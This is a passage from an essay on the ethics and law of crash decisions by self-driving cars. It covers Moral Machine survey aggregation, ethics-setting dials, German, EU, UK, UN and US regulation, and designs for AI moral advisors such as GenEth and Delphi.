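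The sample is large but unrepresentative, since people chose to visit the site. Only 27% of those who gave their details were women, and most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the small one between passengers and pedestrians. This eases concerns about age, sex, income and education, but reweighting can't correct for whatever else leads people to visit such a site.

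The scenarios also leave out risk. Every death is certain, and the car always knows who is a doctor and who is a criminal. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic but say they needed to simplify to keep the project tractable. As a result, the data don't show how people think risk should be distributed, which is what the risk planner depends on. Knowing that someone prefers five deaths to six doesn't tell us whether they think a cyclist's risk should rise by 1% so that a passenger's can fall by 2%.

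### Turning the answers into a vote

Noothigattu's team, which included some of the Moral Machine's creators, used 18.3 million of these decisions from 1.3 million users to build a system that makes such decisions automatically. Their method is a form of preference aggregation, which combines many people's rankings into one collective ranking by a fixed rule.

After collecting the answers, the program learns a model of each voter. It describes every option by 23 features, such as how many girls or elderly men would die and whether they were crossing legally, and gives the voter a weight for each feature. An option's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random variation to the scores. The probability that a voter prefers option X to option Z is then

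P(X over Z) = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

Next, it averages the weights of all the voters to get a single summary model. When a new dilemma comes up, it scores the options with the average weights and chooses the highest. Here is a simplified case with two voters, two features and a choice between killing two adults and killing one child:

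| | Weight per adult killed | Weight per child killed | Score for killing two adults | Score for killing one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Ben | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

According to the model, Ana has a 54% chance of choosing to spare the child. Ben counts all lives equally and is fairly likely to spare the two adults. Averaging their models leads to sparing the adults. This would still be the result with two voters like Ana and one like Ben, although a majority vote would spare the child by two to one.

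Averaging therefore gives more influence to voters with larger weights. The model assumes the same amount of random variation for everyone, so voters who answer more consistently get larger weights. Someone who follows a simple rule every time can therefore influence the result more than someone who thinks hard about each case and sometimes changes her mind.

Noothigattu and colleagues meant the car itself to run the summary model, in a split second, when no technical way out remained and no legal rule settled the matter. The model would then determine what the car does. An engineer could instead use the same model as an advisor, before the car's release, to predict how the public would judge a proposed rule.

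### When the voting rule matters

Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters in their summary model. Under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalizes an option for moving up in someone's ranking, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for the win. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

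The proof depends on a relation called swap-dominance. A swap-dominates B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Suppose that A swap-dominates B but some rule elects B and not A. If the surplus voters who prefer A exchange A and B in their rankings, this only moves B up and A down, so B must still win and A must still lose. But the electorate is now the original one with the labels A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must elect A. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

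Without swap-dominance, the choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. For example, five voters might have to choose whether a car brakes in a straight line (A), swerves left (B) or swerves right (C). Three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so the car brakes. The Borda count gives each voter's first choice 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. A gets 6 points from the three voters who put it first and none from the other two. B wins with 7 points, 3 from the first group and 4 from the second, while C gets 2, so the car swerves left.

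There is an argument for each result. Most voters prefer A to B, but two of the five think A is the worst thing the car could do, and nobody thinks that of B. Under the Borda count, however, A would win by 3 points to 2 if a parked van blocked the path to the right and ruled out C. The car's choice between braking and swerving left would then depend on whether it could also swerve right, even though swerving right is nobody's first choice. Noothigattu and colleagues worried about such inconsistencies and proved that the Borda count avoids them in their model.

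The theorem doesn't apply to the five voters because neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. Three voters rank the options A, B, C and none ranks them B, A, C, which favours A. But two rank them B, C, A and none ranks them A, C, B, which favours B. This pattern can't arise in the summary model, where every option has one average score and the same random variation. The theorem therefore shows that voting rules give the same result once voters' preferences have been averaged into that model, but not that they do so for real electorates.

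Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much the averaging distorts the result. Across 3,000 dilemmas, the summary model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual voters' models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little if the individual models are right. But those models are less reliable, since each is based on only about 14 answers. In a simulation with invented voters, 30 answers per voter produced the correct winner only 84.3% of the time. The team points to later work that eases this problem by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to model each voter.

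### Whether the majority is right

Defenders of aggregation hope that moral mistakes will cancel out, so that the crowd judges better than any of its members. Averaging can cancel mistakes that point in different directions, but it can't remove a prejudice that most people share. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives the example of a culture that values members of an ethnic minority less, whose cars would have that bias built in. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system makes "credible" decisions, and the same paper notes that a credible decision need not be ethical.

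Users of the site were free to choose on any grounds, and someone who spares an executive may simply admire executives. This weakens a possible utilitarian reply that the votes measure how much good each outcome would do.

In a better reply, Noothigattu and colleagues say they would like to build in ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only where the principles give no answer. A principle against racial discrimination would then block the biased car, whatever the majority thought. This is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to the critics. Principles would replace the vote in the cases where majorities are most dangerous, and someone would have to choose those principles on grounds other than their popularity.

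Averaging can also put minorities at a disadvantage. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, model a population of two groups whose members agree among themselves. When the groups disagree about a dilemma, the smaller one gets its way less often than its share of the population would suggest, even if everyone answers honestly. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree about more dilemmas. In the model, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes if the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, and about 13% if they disagree about five in six.

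A minority would do even worse under a majority vote on each dilemma, since it would lose every time. But averaging gives the larger group a reason to misreport its preferences, which can cancel out the smaller group's influence. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever both groups settle on fixed strategies that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Following one randomly chosen person's preferences would remove the incentive to lie and give each group influence in proportion to its size, though few people would want a stranger to decide whom their car hits. Feffer and colleagues would rather have the groups deliberate than rely on a formula alone.

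### Forced choices

The Moral Machine never let users say that a characteristic shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They randomly assigned 2,352 people from broadly representative samples in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. One version asked, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other added a third option, to treat the lives of men and women equally.

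The version that forced participants to choose whom to save closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7% choosing to save women. When participants could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Most also chose equal treatment for age, fitness and social status. In a later study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

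Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the site had made users choose between black and white people. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but they wouldn't have shown that anyone wanted racist cars on the road.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They object that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third option could just as accurately have been called killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in another study. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%).

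Awad and colleagues also had their own unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after the dilemmas, adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Users could put a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. They still wanted cars to favour the young and people who crossed legally.

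The sliders may also have pulled answers towards the user's earlier choices, because each one started at an estimate based on those choices. Even so, the two methods agree more than the dispute suggests, since most people reject ranking by gender, fitness and status when given the chance. The main disagreement is about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment and the site's users did not. The study of the two cars can't settle this because it combined age with gender and status.

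### Ranking people

Many deontologists would say that cars must not spare executives before homeless people, even if better surveys showed that nearly everyone, after careful thought, wanted them to. They would argue that people have equal worth, and that a machine that ranks them wrongs those it puts at the bottom. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) criticizes the Moral Machine experiment for treating fitness, age and "social value" as possible reasons to save one person over another. German guidelines already rule out distinctions based on personal features. Saving five people over one is different, since a car can do that while counting each person once.

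The usual defence of favouring children is that they have more years to lose, not that they are worth more. This is a serious argument about age, but it doesn't support ranking people by status. A car that counted expected years would also favour women over men and fit people over unfit people, because they live longer on average, and most people who use the argument would not like that. Anyone who wants cars to spare children but ignore gender needs a further reason to treat age and gender differently, and the survey figures don't provide one.

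### What the data are for

In 2019 *Nature*, which had published the experiment, ran a letter by Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. John Harris's *The Immoral Machine* (2019) was harsher and attacked the whole plan of discovering "public morality" and then programming cars to match it.

The researchers who ran the experiment deny that they meant this. They wrote that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, and that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They said policymakers need not let cars favour children, women or executives just because the public does. They wanted to tell governments what reaction to expect. For example, a regulator who gives children no special protection should be ready to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

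Using a survey to forecast public anger is modest and defensible. The critics' objections still apply to the work of Noothigattu and colleagues, who used the same data to automate decisions, and several people worked on both projects. The data are also limited as a forecast. In the accepted manuscript of their paper, Awad and colleagues noted that preferences might change once cars had killed identifiable people, and hoped that governments would hold inclusive public consultations.

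## Who should set a car's priorities: owner, maker or law

Regulators can use surveys to predict how people would react to a rule, but surveys don't establish who has the right to make it. The philosopher Jason Millar raised that question in 2014 with the tunnel problem. A self-driving car is carrying one passenger along a single-lane mountain road. Just before the car enters a narrow tunnel, a child runs into the road, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger.

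Millar treated the choice of whether the car should swerve as an end-of-life decision for the passenger. A doctor should not make such a decision for a competent patient without asking, and Millar thought an engineer should not make it for a passenger either. An engineer who programs the car never to swerve answers a moral question on the passenger's behalf, even if she regards it as a technical matter.

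Many respondents to a poll on a robotics website agreed with him. 44% said the passenger should decide, 33% said lawmakers and 12% said the designer or manufacturer. On the case itself, 64% would have the car kill the child. Visitors to such a site are not a representative sample of the public.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient who refuses treatment usually risks only her own life, whereas the passenger's choice also determines whether a child lives. The passenger's consent can justify the car in hitting the wall, but she can't consent on the child's behalf. Millar's argument therefore supports letting her sacrifice herself more strongly than it supports letting her save herself.

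### The ethical knob

Millar wanted designers to build in options that leave the choice to the user. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out what such an option might look like. It is an ethics setting, an adjustable parameter that fixes how a car weighs its passengers' safety against that of others. Their dial has three marked positions:

- **Altruistic:** the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people.
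- **Impartial:** all lives count equally, so the car can minimize deaths. If the numbers are equal, a default or a random choice decides.
- **Egoistic:** the car always saves its passengers.

These positions are enough if the car knows who will die. Since it can only estimate the chances, Contissa and colleagues also describe a dial that turns continuously. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, and each outsider's life gets the remainder. The car compares the manoeuvres by their expected loss and chooses the smaller:

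expected loss = weight × probability of death × number of people at risk

Suppose the car on the bend has one passenger and faces three pedestrians. Swerving into the barrier has an 80% chance of killing the passenger, and holding the course has a 90% chance of killing each pedestrian. With both weights at 0.5, swerving scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 and holding the course scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35, so the car swerves. It holds its course only if the passenger's weight is above about 0.77, which means her life counts more than about 3.4 times as much as each pedestrian's.

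With one life on each side, a much milder preference can change the outcome. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, the passenger's life has a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and holding the course has a 70% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.30 for swerving and 0.28 for holding the course, so the car holds its course, even though that is more likely to kill someone. With a passenger weight of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and would leave each legal system to set a limit on selfishness.

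The impartial position also involves an unstated choice about how to compare risks. Suppose that holding the course has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimizes expected deaths holds its course, since swerving would raise them from 0.9 to 1.8. A car that protects whoever faces the greatest risk swerves, since no one then faces more than a 60% chance of dying. Contissa and colleagues prefer the first rule. Someone who did not know which of the four people she would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car held its course and a 45% chance if it swerved.

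Part of the case for the dial is legal. A human driver who saves her own life by sacrificing someone else's can often plead necessity, but a programmer is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether she can. The dial returns the choice to a person whose own life is at stake. However, the defence normally requires a present danger, and an owner who sets the dial at home isn't in danger yet. Contissa and colleagues reply that she anticipates the danger when she chooses, but that doesn't make the danger present.

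### The prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller argue that the law should impose one setting on every car, to minimize the risk of harm to everyone, instead of allowing personal settings. They think this would be in each owner's interest, even though her car might sometimes sacrifice her. They argue that personal settings would probably produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if no one had acted selfishly.

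This invented example has two owners, Carla and Dev. The figures are deaths per million trips among the people in each owner's car.

| | Dev chooses impartial | Dev chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla chooses impartial** | Carla 2, Dev 2 | Carla 4, Dev 1 |
| **Carla chooses selfish** | Carla 1, Dev 4 | Carla 3, Dev 3 |

Setting her car to selfish lowers Carla's figure from 2 to 1 if Dev's car is impartial, and from 4 to 3 if his is selfish. The same reasoning applies to Dev, so they both end up at 3 when they could both have had 2. Whoever switches back alone goes from 3 to 4. Promising each other to stay impartial won't help much if neither can see the other's dial. A law that fixes both dials at impartial gives each of them 2.

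The problem persists among millions of owners. If their cars meet at random, an owner who switches to a selfish setting always prevents 1 death per million trips in her own car and adds 2 in other people's cars. The extra deaths are spread so thinly that nobody could trace them to her.

Letting makers choose the setting would probably not help. Gogoll and Müller doubt that a worldwide industry could agree on a standard, especially one that customers disliked, and any company that ignored it could advertise a car that protects its buyers. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) reports that a Mercedes representative has already said the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety first.

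### Testing the argument

The argument assumes that owners would choose selfishly. Surveys of what people would buy suggest that many would, but respondents didn't have to pay for their choice. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge a higher premium for egoistic settings. If the premium reflected the full cost to other people, many owners might choose impartial settings without any law.

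Another assumption is that each person's choice puts the others at risk. This is true of Carla and Dev, because both own cars. But a child who walks to school has no dial to set, and a commuter who drives everywhere may never be in her position. A mandatory impartial setting could leave that commuter slightly worse off, so Gogoll and Müller can't appeal to his self-interest. They could still argue that he has no right to shift his risk onto the child, but that argument doesn't rely on a prisoner's dilemma.

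The most doubtful assumption is that settings make a large difference. In the table, Carla's switch to selfish doubles or triples Dev's deaths. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, switching from the egoistic to the collective setting cut other road users' risk by less than a quarter. The dilemma remains when the differences are this small, but other considerations can more easily outweigh it.

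Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a compulsory setting may put people off self-driving cars. Suppose that human drivers have 10 deaths per million trips and that the law reduces the figure for self-driving cars from 3 to 2. If more than one person in eight keeps driving because of the law, it causes more deaths than it prevents. If the law reduces the figure only to 2.8, the threshold is one in 36. These numbers are invented, but a regulator should probably find out how many people would refuse to use the cars before imposing a setting.

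The case for personal choice is also stronger than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, because the dilemma only counts against the selfish half of the dial. An owner who turns it from impartial to altruistic takes on extra risk for other people's benefit. Minimizing deaths gives no answer in the tunnel case, where one life is at stake on each side. A passenger who would rather die than kill a child has a better claim to break that tie than an engineer or a ministry. But she can't make that choice for a daughter in the back seat, so the altruistic setting would need the consent of everyone on board.

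*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings, on deontological and utilitarian grounds, and argues that cars should have none. This could at least stop makers from programming cars to pick victims. But any software that chooses a path has to weigh the passenger's risk against a cyclist's, even if the car has no ethics setting.

### German and EU law

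Kirchmair thinks the law has to decide. He argues that companies and individuals may not make life-or-death choices except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. He also argues that the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to take precautions against deadly risks.

Germany was the first country to legislate comprehensively. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by its transport minister published rules for automated driving that rank human life above animals and property and forbid any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission also concluded that nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer to a genuine dilemma between one life and another, because too much depends on the situation.

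The commission had more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should matter. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, yet said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Kirchmair reports that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation. A German constitutional court judgment about hijacked aircraft had held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The opposing argument was that nobody knows who the victims will be when the programmer writes the rule, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of those who later die because of it. Contissa and colleagues reason in much the same way about the four people who don't know their places.

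The commission was clearer about bystanders, saying that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Under this rule, the car in Nyholm and Smids's case may not swerve onto the pavement and kill the elderly pedestrian, even to save its five passengers from the truck.

Germany's 2021 statute adopted only part of this. Its rules were added to the road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), and remained there after amendments in May 2026. A self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

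The legislature left out the ban on offsetting victims, but it did not require cars to save the greater number either. Kirchmair criticizes it for leaving the question open, and suggests that the state's duty to protect life might even require cars to minimize deaths. A 2022 decree added what he calls the "Mercedes rule", which forbids a car to prioritize the protection of its occupants over that of people outside.

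The EU has similar rules. In 2020 an expert group recommended managing dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk and asked for less opaque algorithms, but its advice was not binding. The binding rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for uses such as driving in a predefined area. It contains both the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics and the rule against putting occupants first. The regulation remains in force, and the European Commission (2026) amended parts of its annex on testing and assessment in March.

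Under the EU regulation, egoistic settings on the dial seem to be illegal, since any weight above 0.5 for passengers puts them ahead of everyone else. The regulation has no matching rule in favour of passengers, so an altruistic setting may be lawful.

The engineer choosing between paths A and B past the cyclist gets less help. Path A follows the rule of minimizing total risk, and path B follows the rule of protecting the person in most danger, but both rules treat passenger and cyclist alike. Under the regulation, the car should also take the vulnerability of road users into account, which favours path B, but the regulation doesn't specify how much weight this should carry.

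### Britain, the UN and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and British roads safer overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put ten draft principles out for consultation on 17 June. Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a careful and competent driver. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to measure one.

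Most of the ten principles concern ordinary driving, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. Under the sixth, which comes closest to crash dilemmas, vehicles should minimize risk to occupants and other road users, avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and minimize potential harm when risks occur. It gives no rule for cases where reducing one group's risk raises another's. Its limit on disproportionate risk applies to increases, so a car that made its passengers much safer and cyclists only slightly safer might satisfy the principle.

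The British standard of a careful and competent driver is a poor model for the tunnel problem. Such a driver would have slowed down before the entrance, which is useful guidance for an engineer. But once the child has fallen, she might save either the child or herself, and on Contissa and colleagues' analysis the law could excuse her for saving herself. If regulators applied the standard to that moment, they might accept a car that protects its passenger first, which EU law forbids.

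The same standard appears in a planned UN regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The vote took place on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

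GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no approach counts as better than the others.

The UN has also drafted a global technical regulation, a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. If a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity", according to a clause quoted by the law firm Sidley. The clause does not settle whether five likely fractures are more severe than one possible death.

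In January, NHTSA (2026) asked the American public to comment on this draft to help form the government's position. The agency has also recently studied how 81 federal safety standards could apply to automated vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) has sought to renew a reduced version of its crash-reporting requirements. None of these measures specifies whom a car should protect. That leaves the choice largely to makers, subject to liability law and to state regulators such as California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

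| | Status | Unavoidable harm | Distinctions between people | Explaining a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German statute and decree | In force | Reduce harm, with human life first; occupants get no priority; silent on numbers | No weighting by personal characteristics | Data storage only |
| EU regulation | In force | Minimize risk; occupants get no priority; silent on numbers | No weighting by personal characteristics | Data storage only |
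| British draft principles | Consultation opened in June 2026 | Minimize potential harm | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group | Left to other rules |
| UN drafts | Regulation open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Mitigate severity | None in the severity clause | Makers must justify the system's overall safety |
| NHTSA's recent measures | Research, consultation and crash reporting | Silent | Silent | Crash reports only |

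The German commission had asked for programming guidelines as transparent as possible and open to independent review. The statute instead requires the owner to store data such as the car's speed, position, acceleration and software version after accidents and near misses. An injured person can demand the data needed for a legal claim.

An investigator could use these records to reconstruct what the car did, but probably not why the software chose one path over another. Explaining the choice would require the risk estimates and weights for each path the car considered. The German list doesn't include them, and the EU regulation requires only the reason for each recorded event, "as appropriate".

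## How moral advisor systems are designed

When the law doesn't set a self-driving car's priorities, the people who write or choose its rules may want advice from a machine. Designers have tried basing this advice on ethicists' verdicts, the user's own values, or large collections of other people's judgments. They have also tried systems that ask questions to make the user think. A parent who asks whether to buy a car that always protects its passengers would get a different kind of reply from each type of system.

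### Learning a principle from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, build systems that learn from experts' verdicts. In 2006, they and a colleague described an early one, MedEthEx, which never got beyond a prototype. It dealt only with whether a health worker should accept a competent patient's refusal of a beneficial treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It learned from example cases to recommend trying again if the refusal was not fully autonomous and the patient would either suffer harm or lose a great benefit.

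*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any kind of dilemma. Ethicists using GenEth describe a case, say which of two actions is better, and score each action on the duties it satisfies or violates. The software then searches for a principle consistent with all their verdicts. The paper's driving example is a car that can take control from its driver. The car would act on its own, but GenEth would have helped people write its rule.

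In one case, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. An action's score is positive if it satisfies a duty and negative if it violates one.

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | −1 | 1 | 2 |

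The verdict is to leave the driver in control, so the last column shows how much better or worse that action does on each duty. GenEth learns from these differences. It also stores the case in reverse, as an example of a wrong verdict.

GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it approves any action over any other, and tightens it until it no longer approves the wrong verdicts. If this also rules out a correct verdict, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it. After six cases, the principle was that one action is better than another if at least one of these is true:

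1. It does better at keeping the car in its lane. (A driver drifts in and out of lane with nothing ahead, so the car should take control.)
2. It does better at preventing a collision. (A driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, so the car should take control.)
3. It does better at preventing imminent harm. (This covers the trip to hospital, and also a driver who is about to hit someone and hasn't braked, where the car should take control.)
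4. It does better at keeping to the speed limit, and is at most one point worse on harm. (A driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason, so the car should take control.)
5. It is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm. (A driver changes into a clear lane to avoid an object, so the car should leave him alone.)

The system can then apply the principle to a new case, such as a driver slightly over the speed limit. Suppose an ethicist scores a takeover at 1 for speed and −1 for autonomy, and leaving the driver alone at −1 and 1. The takeover is then two points better on speed and no worse on harm, so under clause 4 the car takes control, which many drivers would find intrusive. If the ethicist instead thinks slight speeding violates no duty and gives both actions 0 for speed, the car leaves the driver alone under clause 5. The principle gives a definite answer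 either way, but whoever scores the case makes much of the moral judgment before the principle is applied.

The principle contradicts itself in a slightly harder case, where the driver hasn't noticed an object ahead and the car could steer into a clear lane. Taking control is better under clause 2 because it does more to prevent a collision, but leaving the driver in control is better under clause 1 because it does more to keep the car in its lane. Ethicists could fix this by entering the case, and Anderson and Anderson expected more cases to refine the principle. But GenEth guarantees consistency only with the cases it has learned from, and engineers most want advice about conflicts nobody has entered.

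GenEth has other limitations in crash dilemmas. Its driving example includes a single duty to prevent harm to people, which doesn't distinguish passengers from pedestrians. Anderson and Anderson also leave probability to other parts of the system instead of including it in the principle, but an engineer deciding how to distribute small risks needs advice about probabilities above all.

To test GenEth's principles, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four areas, including driving and the MedEthEx dilemma. They agreed with the system in 88% of their answers, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed about 85% of the time. They disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

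Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, which seems to rule out many life-and-death cases. GenEth can still help by showing what the disagreement is about. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the software reports a contradiction, and the ethicists have to find a duty they left out or score the duties on a finer scale. Two ethicists who disagree about the car passing the cyclist could learn whether they recognize different duties, score the same duty differently or weigh the duties differently. GenEth can also trace its advice to particular clauses and cases, which a regulator could check.

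### Applying the user's own values

An advisor can avoid choosing between ethicists by working from the user's values. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed an AI that would prompt and advise its users, monitor physical and environmental conditions that affect their moral decisions, and point out their biases. A hospital might use such a system to warn a doctor at the end of a night shift that she is too tired to choose between two patients without a second opinion.

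Giubilini and Savulescu based their later version on the philosopher Roderick Firth's theory that a moral statement is one to which an ideal observer would react in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It has no personal interests or emotions, judges consistently, and is otherwise like an ordinary person. Critics objected that no human being fits this description, and Giubilini and Savulescu replied that software could come closer.

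Their advisor would have no emotions or interests of its own, and would give the same advice whenever the criteria and the facts were the same. Unlike Firth's observer, which judges from no particular person's point of view, it would judge by the user's values and gather only the facts that those values make relevant.

Most people have no moral theory to type in, so the software could ask them about various situations and work out rules from their answers. They could also choose a version that experts had prepared, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. Sometimes the advice would surprise them. For example, the software might advise a user who wants to help others as effectively as possible to give half her income to charity. She might give a third instead, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit because it helps people reach reflective equilibrium,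 in which they have adjusted their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit.

An advisor that relies on its user's values gives bad advice to a user with bad values. Giubilini and Savulescu propose having a group of moral experts program limits on which values the advisor accepts. Volkman and Gabriels argue in *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) that this leads to a dilemma. If the advisor only makes people more consistent and better informed, it improves them very little. If it pushes them towards particular values, anyone who doesn't already hold those values must either obey the machine or carry on as before.

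The dilemma is less damaging if the aim is to improve an immediate decision rather than the person making it. A doctor who wants to give the ventilator to the patient more likely to survive, but misjudges the odds because she is tired, could save a life by following such an advisor. The advisor would help much less if she didn't know whether survival odds were the right criterion. Landes and colleagues add that people tend to think their values are better than other people's, so a machine programmed with their own values gives them little reason to reconsider. If the machine breaks down, they decide no better than before they had it.

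### Questioning the user

In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant with no preset values that would question its users, as Socrates did, and leave them to find the answer. According to Landes and colleagues, it would supply evidence, ask for definitions, point out contradictions and biases, and suggest how to carry out a decision. Lara's follow-up, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that improving people's morality requires taking their autonomy seriously, and criticizes earlier proposals for moral AI for failing to do so.

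If a doctor said it was only fair to give the ventilator to the younger patient, a Socratic assistant might ask what she meant by "fair". If she meant that the younger patient was more likely to survive, it might ask how reliable the estimates were and whether she would still choose the younger patient if the older one had better odds. She might discover that she had been relying on age rather than the odds of survival.

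Teachers have used software like this for a long time. One early program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a man with severe, very painful burns who demanded that his doctors stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his mother and others. From time to time the program asked whether the doctors should let Cowart die, then offered information that might change the student's mind.

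Volkman and Gabriels like the idea of a Socratic partner but object to its neutrality. They argue that the real Socrates had opinions and that people learn ethics by arguing with others who have opinions. They propose several AI "mentors", each trained in a different tradition, such as a virtual Socrates, Epictetus (the Stoic philosopher) and Confucius. The mentors would argue with the user and perhaps with one another, and the user would make the final decision.

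They thought this was nearly feasible in 2023. Researchers had already trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and experts on Dennett often mistook its sentences for his. Engineers have since begun to combine models in other ways. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, for example, describes an advisor made of several language models working as separate agents.

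A Socratic assistant may leave the user without an answer. Volkman and Gabriels accept this and say that philosophers ought to make moral questions harder. This approach suits a student or a committee drafting a hospital's ventilator policy, but not a doctor with ten minutes to decide. Questioning can also make people better at defending a conclusion they reached for bad reasons, and a user who hears several mentors can side with the one she already agrees with. Volkman and Gabriels would judge success by the clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity of what users say, as teachers judge philosophy students. They say it is an empirical question whether talking to such a machine would improve users in these ways.

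### Learning from many people's judgments

Researchers trained Delphi, a 2021 language model, on 1.7 million judgments by ordinary people about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They took the judgments, which paid online workers had supplied, from existing collections on social norms, short moral stories and social prejudice. Given a new situation in ordinary language, Delphi predicts a fitting judgment, such as "It's bad".

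Delphi's method is close to the one Noothigattu and colleagues used for crash dilemmas, and it can absorb shared prejudices in the same way. But Delphi works from sentences rather than counts of victims, so it can respond to almost anything a user types.

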